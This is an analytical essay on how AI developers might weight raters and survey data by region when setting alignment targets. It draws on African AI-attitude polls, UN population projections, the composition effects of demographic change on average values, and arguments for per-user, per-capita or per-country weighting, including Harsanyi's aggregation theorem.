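Recent polls suggest that people in poorer countries are keener on AI than people in richer ones. In a large study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, people in emerging economies were more willing to trust AI and more excited about its benefits, according to Reuters' *Emerging economies lead the way in AI trust, survey shows* (2025). The FII Institute, a Saudi-based foundation, polled 61,316 people in 32 countries in August and September 2025. Nigeria and Ghana stood out, with 92% of respondents saying AI matters in daily life, according to TechCabal's *AI optimism is sky-high in Africa*.

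These results probably describe people who are online better than people who aren't. Two-thirds of the people in the Melbourne study used AI regularly, which is a lot for a sample meant to represent whole countries. In much of Africa, a sample of people who are online would leave out most of the population. Afrobarometer's *Digital divide in Africa closing but participation in digitalised economy still uneven* (2025) concludes that a lack of devices, electricity, internet access and skills excludes most Africans from the digital economy. The same barriers keep them out of the online work through which developers recruit raters.

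People who are enthusiastic about AI can also worry about it. *Connected and Concerned*, by Asunka and English, reports that 52% of internet users in seven African countries that Afrobarometer surveyed in late 2024 were concerned about the security of their personal information online. Only 32% of respondents felt even somewhat familiar with the tools for protecting it. A Nigerian who loves chatbots may still want them to be much more careful with her data than their makers assumed.

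These surveys don't show what people want a chatbot to tell them about marriage or God. But surveys can reach the offline majority. Earlier waves of the World Risk Poll included questions about the risks of AI, which interviewers could ask people who had never used it. Afrobarometer could add a few questions about AI in the same way.

### Why weights cannot repair thin data

The surveys show what Africa's share of a target would need to reflect. Keeping the existing raters and giving the African ones more weight would reduce the effective sample size. In the invented pool of 1,000 raters, 20 of them in Africa, raising Africa's weight to 19% cut it to about 400.

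That number comes from asking how many equally weighted people would give an equally precise answer. If individual answers vary with variance σ², an unweighted average of n people has variance σ²/n, while a weighted average has variance σ² × Σw² / (Σw)². Setting the two equal gives the formula of the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

If the developer later raised Africa's weight to 37%, roughly its projected share of the world's population in 2100, each African rater would count 18.5 times and the effective sample size would fall to about 138.

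The same 20 people represent Africa whatever weight it is given. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. This would add about 4 points of uncertainty to the overall result when Africa's weight is 19%, and about 8 when it is 37%. The 20 people are not a random sample, and if they are mostly English-speaking graduates in Lagos and Nairobi, reweighting makes the target follow English-speaking graduates more closely.

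Survey analysts sometimes cap extreme weights to keep estimates precise. If each African rater counted four times and everyone else once, the effective sample size would be about 864, but Africa's share would be only 7.5%, so most of the correction would be lost.

More respondents would solve the problem, and even a modest survey helps. Gallup's weights for its 1,000 Nigerian interviews have a design effect of 2.15, so the interviews are about as precise as a simple random sample of 465. Gallup also interviews people in small clusters, and neighbours tend to resemble each other. In an illustration from Lloyd's Register Foundation, clustering multiplies the variance by a further 1.9. If the same held in Nigeria, the sample would be equivalent to about 245 people and have a margin of error of about 6 points, which is still a much sounder basis for a weight than 20 volunteers from a whole continent.

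Surveying these regions is also not very expensive by the standards of AI development. A grant of 2.88 million Swedish kronor, about $300,000, funded the World Values Survey's 4,000 interviews in South Africa. Simulating the missing people with a language model would cost even less, but Jian and colleagues found that models imitate people in richer countries more accurately, so the simulated answers would be least accurate in poorer countries, where real answers are scarcest.

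### From survey answers to preferences over replies

Even good samples leave four difficulties, the first of which is translation. GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* records that the World Values Survey conducted its Indian interviews only in Hindi and its Pakistani ones only in Urdu. Hindi is the first language of fewer than half of Indians, and Urdu of fewer than a tenth of Pakistanis. People who don't speak the survey language well are likely to be missing from the sample or to answer in a second language. Gallup did much better in India in 2025, when it used eleven languages.

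Even a correct translation can fail if people understand the idea differently. Before adding new questions in 2025, Gallup discussed them with 90 people in eight countries, including India, Nigeria and South Africa, and revised the wording. Developers could do the same with pairs of chatbot replies. They could also record the language of each answer and check whether Hindi and Tamil speakers still differ after accounting for age and education. Some categories may not be available. Pew Research Center (2026) does not ask people in Ghana, India, Kenya or Pakistan to place themselves on a left–right scale, so developers cannot use its data to balance raters there by ideology.

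Some people agree with whatever survey statement they hear. If this habit is more common in one country than another, it will look like a difference in values. Gallup (2025) uses mostly yes-or-no questions to reduce differences in how cultures use answer scales. That deals with people who avoid the ends of a five-point scale, but not with people who tend to say yes. Afrobarometer's pairs of opposing statements are better for this, since respondents can't agree with both.

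If a survey has to use single statements, the analyst can give half the sample a statement and the other half its opposite. Suppose 70% of the first half agree that wives should obey their husbands, and 50% of the second half agree that they need not. These figures add up to 120%, so some people must be willing to agree with either statement. If everyone else answers consistently, the excess 20% is their share of the sample, and the true level of support among the rest is (70 − 20) / 80, or 62.5%.

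Fear of speaking openly is harder to correct for. Okello and colleagues report that only 39% of people across the 38 countries feel completely free to say what they think. In Nigeria the figure is 23%, and half of Nigerians feel not very free or not at all free. Gallup also did not ask in Niger whether the government cares about people's wellbeing, and it left out its questions on discrimination in Saudi Arabia.

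The idea that Africans who favour letting the government ban organisations are afraid to say otherwise does not fit the country figures well. Tanzania and Sierra Leone have the lowest support for freedom of association, at 29%, yet in both at least half of people say they feel completely free to speak. In Congo-Brazzaville, only 7% say they feel completely free, but 76% support freedom of association. This is only weak evidence that the Tanzanian answers are sincere, because frightened people may also exaggerate how free they are.

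One way to protect respondents is a list experiment. The interviewer reads half the sample a list of three harmless statements and the other half the same list plus a sensitive one, and asks only how many they agree with. Nobody reveals their view of the sensitive statement, but if the averages are 1.5 and 1.8, about 30% of people agree with it. This estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error of around 12 points for 1,000 people and typical variation in the counts. The method estimates agreement for a group, not for individuals, so it can be used to check a country's position but doesn't supply comparisons to train on.

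People who are unsure or uneasy may also say they don't know. Pew Research Center (2026) keeps some of its 2023 Indian results apart from the newer ones because the share of people who did not answer was so different. An analyst who drops the "don't knows" assumes they would have split like everyone else, so each country's "don't know" share is worth publishing before averaging.

The last and largest difficulty is that people's moral views may not predict which replies they prefer. A person can think divorce is wrong and still not want a chatbot to say so to a stranger whose husband hits her. The assumption in the earlier example, that German and Indian raters would choose replies that matched their own moral views, kept the arithmetic simple but may well be false. General values are evidence about preferences over replies, but nobody will know how strong that evidence is until the same people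 have answered questions about both.

Researchers could measure how people's values relate to the AI replies they prefer by adding pairs of replies to an ordinary values survey, with an interviewer reading them aloud where necessary. Suppose that in India 60% of those who think divorce is wrong choose the disapproving reply, and only 5% of the others do. The expected share for the whole country is then 0.65 × 60% + 0.35 × 5%, or about 41%, well below the 65% who disapprove of divorce. Researchers could use the same two rates to predict the share in a country with only survey data. In Nigeria, where 55% disapprove of divorce, the prediction would be 0.55 × 60% + 0.45 × 5%, or about 35%.

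This works only if the candidate replies differ in the values they reflect. Zhang and colleagues found a simple way to get such replies by asking a model to write all four together and make them represent diverse values. With this prompt, the chance that at least one reply leaned traditional rose from 15% to 60%.

The Nigerian prediction also assumes that disapproval of divorce has the same effect on people's choices in Nigeria as in India. The effect might differ if Nigerians expect a machine to defer to family or clergy on divorce, or to stay out of the subject. A few hundred interviews in Nigeria would test the assumption, and until someone does them, a weight based on the prediction should count as a guess.

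## Projecting where people will live and how average values will move

Surveys describe people alive now, but an alignment target may stay in use for years while the population it serves changes. To estimate how quickly a set of weights will go out of date, a developer needs to forecast how many people will live in each region and what they will value. Population forecasts are fairly reliable for about thirty years, but forecasts of values have sometimes gone wrong within ten.

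### How the UN makes a projection

Every population projection rests on a simple identity:

population next year = population this year + births − deaths + net migration

The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) uses the cohort-component method to project the populations of 237 countries and areas, one year at a time, for each sex and single year of age. Suppose a country has 100,000 women aged 30. If women of that age have 120 births per 1,000 in a year, they will have 12,000 babies, and if 2 in 1,000 die, 99,800 will reach 31. The calculation does the same for every other age, adds the babies at age zero, adjusts for migration, and starts again with the following year.

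Future rates of fertility, mortality and migration are much harder to get right than the arithmetic of a population projection. Where large families are still common, the UN assumes that fertility will keep falling. In many countries where women have fewer than two children on average, it assumes a slight recovery, because 39 countries have already had one. It simulates 2,000 futures for each country, each with its own path of fertility, life expectancy and migration. The medium variant, the UN's central projection, uses the average path for fertility and mortality and the median path for migration. A 95% range covers the middle 95% of the simulated futures.

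The high and low variants have no probability attached. They show what would happen if women everywhere had half a child more or fewer than in the medium variant, with the difference phased in over about ten years and then kept until 2100. Fertility in individual countries could easily differ that much from the forecast, but it is much less likely to differ by the same amount and in the same direction in every country for most of a century.

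The probability ranges also leave out uncertainty about how many people there are today. For 23 countries and areas, the latest census data the UN had were from before 2009. Nigeria last held a census in 2006 and the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 1984, so the starting populations for two of the countries that matter most to future weights are themselves estimates.

### Where people will live

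In the medium variant of the UN Population Division's 2024 projections, the world's population grows from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then falls to 10.2 billion by 2100. The 95% range for 2100 is 9.0 to 11.4 billion. The UN Population Division (2025) describes the projections as a biennial update, so a new edition was due in 2026, but in late October 2026 it still presented the 2024 edition as its flagship report.

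Africa accounts for most of the growth. According to Pew Research Center's *5 facts about Africa’s population growth*, which uses the UN's figures, the continent's share of the world's people will rise from 19% now to about 37% in 2100, when it will have 3.8 billion people. The table gives shares of the world's population calculated from the UN's medium variant projection. Its row for sub-Saharan Africa leaves out North Africa and Sudan.

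| | 2024 | 2054 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 15.1% | 22.5% | 32.8% |
| – Nigeria | 2.8% | 3.8% | 4.7% |
| – DR Congo | 1.3% | 2.4% | 4.2% |
| India | 17.8% | 17.3% | 14.8% |
| China | 17.5% | 12.5% | 6.3% |
| Pakistan | 3.1% | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| Germany | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.7% |

China's weight falls the most, by 11 percentage points, as its population drops from 1.42 billion to about 640 million. Germany's falls by less than half a point. Under per-capita weighting, a large part of Africa's gain comes from China, although people often picture the demographic shift as Africa gaining on the West. The shift's effect on a target therefore depends heavily on how African opinion differs from Chinese opinion.

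The Democratic Republic of the Congo and Tanzania are among the fastest-growing countries, and both are missing from the World Values Survey. By 2100, the Democratic Republic of the Congo's population is projected to quadruple to 429 million and Tanzania's to reach 262 million. Together they would have about 7% of the world's people, slightly more than China.

Africa's share also depends on which people are counted. Its median age is about 19, and it has 28% of the world's under-25s. Pew's percentages and the UN's world total imply that it has about 13% of people aged 25 and over. By 2100 those shares are projected to be 46% and about 34%. A rater pool that was 13% African today would have a representation ratio of 1 if the target covered only people aged 25 and over, but about 0.7 if it covered everyone. Since most values surveys interview only adults, weighting their answers by total population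 assumes that children would answer as adults do.

In 2051, most Africans aged 25 or over will be people who were under 25 in 2026. About 60% of Africans are now under 25, compared with about 36% of people elsewhere, and everyone alive now who survives to 2051 will be at least 25 by then. A survey of Africans aged 15 to 24 may therefore be more useful for forecasting than a survey of all African adults.

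### How wrong the shares could be

Much of the population growth up to 2054 would happen even if fertility everywhere immediately dropped to replacement level, where each generation just replaces the last. This is because past growth has left the world with many young people who have yet to have children. The UN attributes 79% of the increase, about 1.4 billion people, to this momentum.

This makes the middle of the century fairly predictable. The sub-Saharan countries that are still growing have nearly all of the region's people, and the 95% range for their population in 2054 is 2.1 to 2.4 billion. If the rest of the world follows the medium variant, the region's share will be between about 22% and 24%. In 2100 the range is 2.7 to 4.5 billion, which gives a share of 28% to 40%.

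Africa's share of the world's population in 2100 would stay fairly close to 37% in both the high and low variants, which put the continent's population at 5.2 billion and 2.7 billion. The variants change fertility everywhere, so the world total changes too, and dividing these figures by the medium variant's total of 10.2 billion gives incorrect shares of 51% and 26%. Africa's share would probably be slightly higher in the low variant, because half a child fewer per woman is a bigger proportional drop where families are already small.

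Africa's share of the world's population would move much more if Africa alone departed from the forecast. If every other region followed the medium variant, Africa would have about 30% of the world's people with a population of 2.7 billion, and about 45% with 5.2 billion. The weights therefore depend on whether African fertility falls faster or slower than expected relative to fertility elsewhere.

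Rival projections disagree mostly about the total population. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre in Seattle, forecast in 2020 that the world would have 8.8 billion people in 2100, 1.4 billion fewer than the UN now expects. Its model ties fertility to women's education and access to contraception, while the UN extrapolates from past fertility. But IHME still expected about 3.1 billion people in sub-Saharan Africa, 35% of its total, so a developer using per-capita weights would have given the region nearly the same weight under either forecast.

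A newer forecast differs even more from the UN's. According to a Chinese news report, 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect the population to peak at 9.0 billion in 2056, nearly thirty years earlier than the UN does. They think global fertility may already have dropped below replacement level in 2026. The UN does not expect the global rate to fall to 2.1 births per woman until the late 2040s.

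Much of this disagreement is about whether fertility recovers once it is low. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found that fertility was still trending downwards in 219 countries and territories, with no clear sign of long-term stabilisation in any of them. If they are right about China and Europe, those regions will shrink faster than the UN expects and Africa's share of the world's population will be higher. But they also report rapid fertility declines in sub-Saharan Africa, which would lower that share. A developer therefore can't tell from an earlier global population peak alone which way to adjust the weights.

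Projections beyond 2100 depend almost entirely on assumptions about long-run fertility. *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026), from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), describes four IIASA scenarios. In the central one, which is close to the UN's, population peaks around 2080 and declines 2.4% by 2100. The largest and smallest differ by a factor of 1.6 in 2100 and 16 in 2300, when the totals range from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion.

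The UN's past revisions also give some idea of how reliable its distant projections are. In 2013 it estimated about a 30% chance that the world's population would stop growing this century, and it now estimates 80%. The 2019 edition projected that the population would reach 10.9 billion in 2100 and still be growing, according to the data-visualisation site Voronoi. By 2022 the UN expected a peak of 10.4 billion in 2086, as the advocacy group Population Connection notes, and two years later it projected a lower peak in 2084. Recent revisions have all been downward, which is some reason to expect the next one to be lower too.

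Revisions for single countries have been far larger. The 2019 edition projected that Nigeria would have 733 million people in 2100, and the 2024 edition projects 477 million, about a third fewer. Africa's projected share of the world's population has been much steadier because errors in different countries partly cancel out. In 2013 the UN projected that Africa would have about 4.2 billion of the world's 10.9 billion people in 2100, or 39%, two percentage points above the current projection.

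The UN has projected population well over shorter periods. In 1958 it projected about 6.3 billion people for 2000, within about 3% of the true figure. The US National Research Council's review *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) found that projections for the world were more accurate than those for individual countries, for the same reason. A developer can therefore be much more confident about a regional weight for 2050 than about separate weights for Nigeria and its neighbours.

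### The composition effect

Population growth changes the world's average opinion even if opinion stays the same in every region. The per-capita average weights each region's support for a policy, v_r, by its share of the world's people, s_r:

A = sum over regions of s_r × v_r

In an invented example, region A has 19% of the world's people, and support for a policy is 20% there and 60% elsewhere. The average is 0.19 × 20% + 0.81 × 60% = 52.4%. Later, region A has 37% of the world's people, and support has risen to 35% there and 70% elsewhere. The average is now 0.37 × 35% + 0.63 × 70% = 57.05%.

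That rise of 4.65 points combines two changes that pull in opposite directions. To separate them, write Δ for the change in a quantity and use a bar for the average of its starting and final values. Then

ΔA = sum of (Δs_r × v̄_r) + sum of (s̄_r × Δv_r)

The first sum is the composition effect, which comes only from regions growing at different rates. The second is the effect of opinion changing within regions. Here they are

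composition: 0.18 × 27.5 − 0.18 × 65 = −6.75 points

change within regions: 0.28 × 15 + 0.72 × 10 = +11.4 points

Region A's growth therefore lowered the average by 6.75 points, but rising support in both places more than offset this. If support had stayed at 20% in region A and 60% elsewhere, the average would have fallen by 7.2 points to 45.2%. This drop is slightly larger than 6.75 points because it uses the starting gap of 40 points between the regions, while the formula uses the average of that gap and the final gap of 35 points.

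With two regions, the composition effect is the change in population share multiplied by the gap in opinion. An 18-point change in share would move the average by only 1.8 points on a question where the regions are 10 points apart. If population shares shifted at the speed the UN projects for Africa, the 7.2-point drop in the example would take about 75 years, or roughly a tenth of a point a year. Public opinion often changes much faster. Gallup found that American support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to about 70% in the early 2020s, an average of more than 1.5 points a year.

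In real survey data, the size of the effect varies by subject. In Pew's 2025 figures for India, Nigeria, Kenya and Germany, an average of 59.9% of people call divorce morally unacceptable when the countries are weighted by their 2024 populations. If opinion in each country stays the same and the weights change to the UN's projected populations for 2100, the average is 59.1%. It hardly changes because Nigerians and Kenyans disapprove of divorce less than Indians do, so their growing share of the population lowers the average by roughly as much as Germany's shrinking share raises it.

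The result is different for homosexuality. With Pew's 2019 figures for India, Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa, the average share of people who say society should accept it falls from 33.0% to 30.1%, mostly because Nigeria's population doubles and only 7% of Nigerians agreed. Four countries don't represent the world, but the comparison shows why we shouldn't assume that population growth makes the average person more traditional on every subject.

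The composition effect also depends on the weighting rule. If every country counts equally, population growth doesn't change any country's weight, so the effect is zero.

### Is the world becoming more religious?

The best-known argument that composition will dominate is about religion. In *Sacred and Secular* (2004), the political scientists Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart argued that people who grow up with poverty, disease and early death tend to stay religious, while people who grow up in security tend to become less religious. Rich countries were therefore becoming more secular, but because secular countries had few children and religious ones had many, they concluded that the world as a whole was becoming more religious.

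Pew's *The Future of World Religions* (2015) projected that people with no religion would fall from 16% of the world's population in 2010 to 13% in 2050, even though their numbers were growing in Europe and North America. Muslims would rise from 23% to 30%. Christians would stay at about 31%, but sub-Saharan Africa's share of the world's Christians would rise from 24% to 38%. Pew used the same kind of method as the UN, with religious groups added, and allowed for people changing religion in 70 countries where it had data.

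Events since then have partly gone the other way. *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* (Pew, 2025) found that people with no religion rose from 23.3% to 24.2% of the world's population, even though they were older and had fewer children than religious people. This was mainly because many people left Christianity. Over those ten years, change inside countries outweighed the composition effect.

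The two reports also differ on the starting point. Pew first estimated that 16% of people were religiously unaffiliated in 2010, then revised the figure to 23%, mainly because it changed how it measured religion in China. That revision is more than twice as large as the decline Pew had forecast for the following forty years. A developer who wanted to weight people by religion would face more uncertainty about the present than about four decades of population growth.

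Inglehart also changed his mind about the trend. In *Giving Up on God* (2020), he reported that 33 of 49 countries had become more religious between 1981 and 2007, but that 43 of the 49 had become less religious between about 2007 and 2019. His earlier theory doesn't rule out this reversal. If security makes people less religious and leads them to have fewer children, then as a poor country develops, its population will grow more slowly and become more secular at around the same time.

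The UN expects Africa's fertility to fall from 3.9 births per woman now to 2.0 by the end of the century. The likely causes, such as more schooling for girls and fewer child deaths, may also change what Africans think about family and religion. This is a serious problem for any forecast that projects population forward but holds values fixed. Keeping African opinions at today's levels until 2100 is useful for measuring the composition effect, but it makes a poor prediction.

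### Are regions moving closer together?

The best recent evidence is that countries' values have moved further apart on average. Joshua Jackson and Danila Medvedev (2024) found this in *Worldwide divergence of values*, using World Values Survey data from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. The widest divergence was over tolerance and self-expression, mainly between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. This is evidence against the idea that development changes values in the same way everywhere. If it did, the gaps between regions should eventually shrink, and the composition effect would shrink with them.

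Divergence can make the world average fall even if support doesn't fall anywhere. In the invented example, suppose region A's support had stayed at 20% while support elsewhere still rose to 70%. The final average would be 0.37 × 20% + 0.63 × 70% = 51.5%, slightly below the initial 52.4%. A journalist looking only at the average might wrongly conclude that people were turning against the policy.

Jackson and Medvedev also found that neighbouring countries' values had become more alike, even as regions diverged from one another. This makes regional weights somewhat more defensible. But the World Values Survey has covered few sub-Saharan countries, and different countries took part in different waves. So the evidence is strongest for the West's divergence from other regions and weaker for changes within Africa.

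### How opinion changes inside a country

The second half of the formula gives each region a single average value that rises or falls. That average moves as people change their minds, as younger people replace older ones who die, and as some groups have more children than others. These processes run at different speeds, so it helps to know which one is causing the change on a given subject.

Differences in family size can shift average values within a country, much as the composition effect does between countries. In *Differential fertility makes society more conservative on family values* (2020), Tom Vogl and Jeremy Freese used the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American adults, and found that people from larger families were more likely to oppose abortion and same-sex marriage, largely because those families were more religious and less educated. They estimated that this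 had raised the number of adults opposed to same-sex marriage in 2018 by 17%, from 46.9 million to 54.8 million.

The extra 7.9 million people are about 3% of American adults. Gallup found that support for same-sex marriage rose by 25 percentage points in the fourteen years to 2018. Differences in family size therefore slowed this change, but only slightly. They might matter more on a subject where few people change their minds, or in a country where religious and secular families differ more in size. Vogl and Freese studied only the United States and found the pattern only for issues about the traditional family.

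Generational replacement usually has a stronger effect. If adult life lasts about 60 years and people entering adulthood are 30 points more supportive of something than those who are dying, average support will rise by about half a point a year without anyone changing their mind. Replacement should be quicker in Africa, where young people make up a larger share of the population. The 45.2% in the invented example therefore assumes both that nobody changes their mind and that each new generation agrees with the one it replaces.

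Religion in the United States seems to fit this pattern. In *Is the United States a Counterexample to the Secularization Thesis?* (2016), David Voas and Mark Chaves found that American religiosity had been declining for decades because each generation was less religious than the one before. Support for same-sex marriage fits much less well. In *Decomposing Trends in Attitudes Toward Gay Marriage* (2011), Dawn Baunach found that most of the increase in support between 1988 and 2006 came from change within generations.

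Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey (2020) offer an explanation in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, which used surveys that interviewed the same Americans three times over four years. On most subjects, people's answers changed but tended to return to where they had been. Lasting change was uncommon, and was more likely among young people and on issues getting a lot of public attention. Gay rights were such an issue. A forecaster can therefore do reasonably well by tracking how younger generations replace older ones until a subject becomes a public controversy, but there is no obvious way to know when that will happen.

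Two difficulties remain in using this method in Africa. First, a single survey can't show whether young people differ from their elders because of when they were born or because they are young, in which case they may come to agree with their elders as they age. Separating the two explanations takes repeated surveys over decades. Afrobarometer has these for democracy and government, but they are scarce for most moral questions. Second, nearly all studies of generational change come from rich countries.

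### How far ahead value forecasts have lasted

At least one long-range forecast of changing values has largely proved correct. In the early 1970s, Inglehart noticed that younger Western Europeans cared more about self-expression and less about economic and physical security than their elders did. He predicted that these priorities would spread as younger generations replaced older ones. In *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006* (2008), he found that the generational differences had lasted and that the shift had largely happened. Inglehart was assessing his own prediction, and it covered only a few rich democracies, but 35 years is a long time for such a forecast to hold.

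Forecasts that depended on people keeping the same views have done worse. Pew's projection for people with no religion got the direction of change wrong for its first decade, and the global trend that Norris and Inglehart described in 2004 seems to have reversed within a few years in most of the countries Inglehart studied. A 1996 forecast of American support for same-sex marriage based on generational replacement alone would have been far too low by 2010. None of these forecasts allowed for AI systems that might influence what people believe.

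In the invented example, average support depends more on how values change than on how population does. If support ends at 35% in region A and 70% elsewhere, and region A's share of the population is anywhere from 30% to 45% (the range that results if Africa alone follows the UN's low or high variant), average support falls between about 54% and 60%. If region A's share is instead fixed at 37% and values vary, the average is 45.2% if neither region changes, 51.5% if only the rest of the world does, and 57.05% if both do. These value scenarios differ by about 12 points, more than twice the range that comes from population.

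A developer who needs a weight for the 2030s can therefore use the UN's projected regional population shares with little risk, but relying on a forecast of opinion would be unwise. Surveying people again about every five years would reduce the error far more than a better population model could.

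## Choosing how to weight the people alive today

A developer who knows how many people live in each country still has to decide how much influence each person should have. India has about 17 times as many people as Germany. A developer could give it 17 times Germany's weight, the same weight, or something in between. The weight could also depend on how many Indians use the system, or on how much it affects them. Each rule has a serious argument behind it, and the rules lead to very different targets.

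### What the raters are there to do

Some rating tasks don't need population weights. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how to leave a violent husband. Whether a reply would put her in danger is a question of fact, and some people know relevant things that others don't, such as what the local police do when a wife reports her husband. Coyne argues that when raters supply evidence about facts like this, a wide range of experience in the pool matters more than the right proportions. People who have been in a situation can often foresee harms that outsiders miss.

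Proportional sampling can even make hazards harder to find. A pool of 1,000 raters that matched the world's population would include about 14 people from the Democratic Republic of the Congo. If one Congolese adult in 20 knows about a danger, the chance that at least one of those 14 does is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. With 100 Congolese raters, it would be over 99%. The same pool would have 178 Indians, more than enough to find a danger that one Indian in 20 knows about. A developer looking for hazards should therefore hire extra people from places with few raters in the pool, and should take one rater's warning seriously even if the other 999 saw no problem.

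Proportional representation matters when raters report what a community believes. To find out whether Nigerians consider a word offensive, a developer needs raters who resemble Nigeria's population. Coyne adds that the result should be a percentage rather than a majority verdict, because the developer is also trying to measure how much people disagree.

Proportion matters even more when raters have authority to settle a question. Coyne compares such a pool to a "mini-legislature". Nobody elected its members, so their claim to decide for other people depends on two conditions: they are a random, representative sample, and the developer has agreed to follow their verdict. A company that drops raters for disagreeing with its own labels destroys that claim. If it still advertises the result as the public's choice, it appears to share responsibility with the public while keeping control.

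Coyne would leave a chatbot's tone to its designers, treat medication doses as a matter of fact, and give political controversies to raters with authority. Whether a default reply should disapprove of divorce resembles the political cases, because reasonable people persistently disagree about it and no independent standard settles it. A developer needs a weighting rule for questions like this.

### Weighting by use

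The simplest rule for a company is to count its users. They live with the model's defaults every day, many pay for it, and the company already has the data. This works well for tone and format, which affect only the user.

For contested moral questions the rule is much harder to defend. Seth Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, points out that markets also combine people's preferences, but let the wealthy count for more. A company can avoid this by counting each user once, whatever they pay. But it will still leave out people who can't get online. Suppose that 60% of people outside Africa use a chatbot and 15% of Africans do. Africa's weight is then

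0.19 × 15% / (0.19 × 15% + 0.81 × 60%) ≈ 5.5%

If Africa's rate of use matched the rest of the world's, its weight would rise to 19%, even if its population and people's views stayed the same. Weighting by use therefore makes a region's weight depend heavily on electricity and the price of phones.

The rule can also reinforce itself. If a model serves some people badly, fewer of them will use it, so they will get less weight and the next version may serve them worse. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) describes a similar loop in predictive policing, where software learns from biased arrest records. The communities the software affects most are the least able to get it corrected, so in practice their interests hardly count.

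A company could instead count everyone who would use the system if they were able to. This rule is fairer, but for a general-purpose chatbot it would include most of humanity, making it nearly the same as per-capita weighting.

### Counting every person once

The main argument for per-capita weighting is that people are moral equals. Living in Kinshasa instead of Munich doesn't make someone's life or opinions matter less, so it shouldn't reduce their say in how an AI system behaves.

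The economist John Harsanyi turned this idea into a thought experiment in which you rank possible states of the world without knowing which living person you will be, but with an equal chance of being each of them. Greaves explains in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Harsanyi identified this position with the moral point of view because it gives everyone's interests equal weight. You would have a 17.8% chance of being Indian, a 1.4% chance of being Congolese and a 1.0% chance of being German, so it would be rational to care about what happens in those countries in the same proportions.

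Alignment researchers more often cite another of Harsanyi's results, the aggregation theorem of 1955, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes in a critique of the practice. The theorem has three conditions:

1. Each person ranks risky prospects consistently. This means we can give every outcome a number, called its utility, so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility.
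2. The overall ranking, which the AI would follow, is consistent in the same way.
3. If everyone thinks prospect A is at least as good as B, the overall ranking agrees. If someone also strictly prefers A, the overall ranking puts A higher.

Harsanyi proved that the overall utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

The third condition makes U depend only on the individual utilities, since two outcomes must rank equally overall whenever everyone is indifferent between them. The first two mean that the utility of a fifty-fifty gamble between two outcomes is midway between the utilities of those outcomes, both for each person and overall. Only a weighted sum of the individual utilities, possibly plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking, satisfies both requirements.

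This result doesn't show that the weights should be equal. A person's utilities have no natural unit. If we double all of one woman's numbers, they still describe the same preferences, and if we also halve her weight, U stays the same. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) concludes that the theorem can't guarantee equal weights unless the scale of each person's utility has meaning. Even with a common scale, a target that gave each German a weight of 1,000 and each Indian a weight of 1 would meet all three of Harsanyi's conditions.

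Equal weights need a further assumption. In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2024) add anonymity, meaning the overall ranking stays the same if two people swap preferences. They also add conditions on which options are relevant to a choice. Under these axioms, the overall ranking comes from scaling each person's utility from 0 for their worst option to 1 for their best, then adding the utilities with equal weights.

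Someone still has to decide which options the 0 and the 1 refer to. Peitler and Schlag discuss an example by the economist David Pearce, in which four of five children each get 1,001 toys under plan x and 1,000 under plan y. The fifth child has a fatal illness that only plan y cures. If x and y are the only options on the scale, each of the first four children has a utility of 1 for x and 0 for y, and the fifth has the reverse, so x wins by 4 to 1. If the scale also includes plans under which one of the other children would die, losing one toy barely lowers a child's utility, so plan y scores nearly 5 and plan x scores 4.

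When each rater picks one of two replies and every pick counts equally, the resulting preference data are a headcount that, like the two-option scale, doesn't reflect how much each rater had at stake. Weighting comparisons per capita is therefore fair only to the extent that raters have similar stakes. Developers could test whether they do by asking raters to place both replies on a scale that also includes a much better reply and a much worse one.

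Philosophers and economists have also challenged Harsanyi's conditions. If two patients need the only dose of a medicine and would benefit equally, a weighted sum with equal weights gives the same score to tossing a coin as to giving the dose to one of them outright, although the coin seems fairer. Greaves also cites an argument that people are the final authority on their tastes but not on facts. If most people wrongly believe that a reply is safe, following their preferences will harm them, which is another reason not to settle factual questions by headcount.

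In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) reach a similar starting point by a different argument. They want the most powerful AI systems to follow the "will of humanity", which they define as every living person's considered preferences about the future. They argue that humanity should choose its own future, and that any other target risks taking some of that choice away. They picture these preferences as a huge table with a row for each person and a column for each thing people might want.

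Konya and colleagues give each person one row in their table, which settles who has standing and suggests per-capita weighting, but they take no position on how to combine the rows. Nobody could fill in the whole table. They calculate that if every person contributed one item and then spent a year judging items at ten seconds each, humanity would complete 0.04% of it. Any real version would have to be a sample, so someone would still have to decide whom to sample.

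Per-capita weighting gives weight to individuals, and people in the same country don't vote as a bloc. In the survey figures above, two randomly chosen Indians disagree 46% of the time about whether divorce is wrong. This helps answer the most common worry about per-capita weighting, that a few large countries will dominate, since India and China together have 35% of the world's people. The worry is more serious where large countries are nearly unanimous. On those subjects, people in a small country with unusual views would lose every time, and they would need either their own default or rights that no majority can override.

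### Counting every country once

Equal-country weighting protects small countries directly. The best argument for it is that countries are communities with their own languages, laws and ways of settling disputes about marriage or speech, so each should have a say as a community. The United Nations General Assembly similarly gives each member one vote.

Giving every country equal weight currently favours Africa, which has 54 of the UN's 193 members, or 28%, but only 19% of the world's people. The advantage would disappear later this century, because Africa's share of the population is expected to reach about 37% while its share of countries stays the same.

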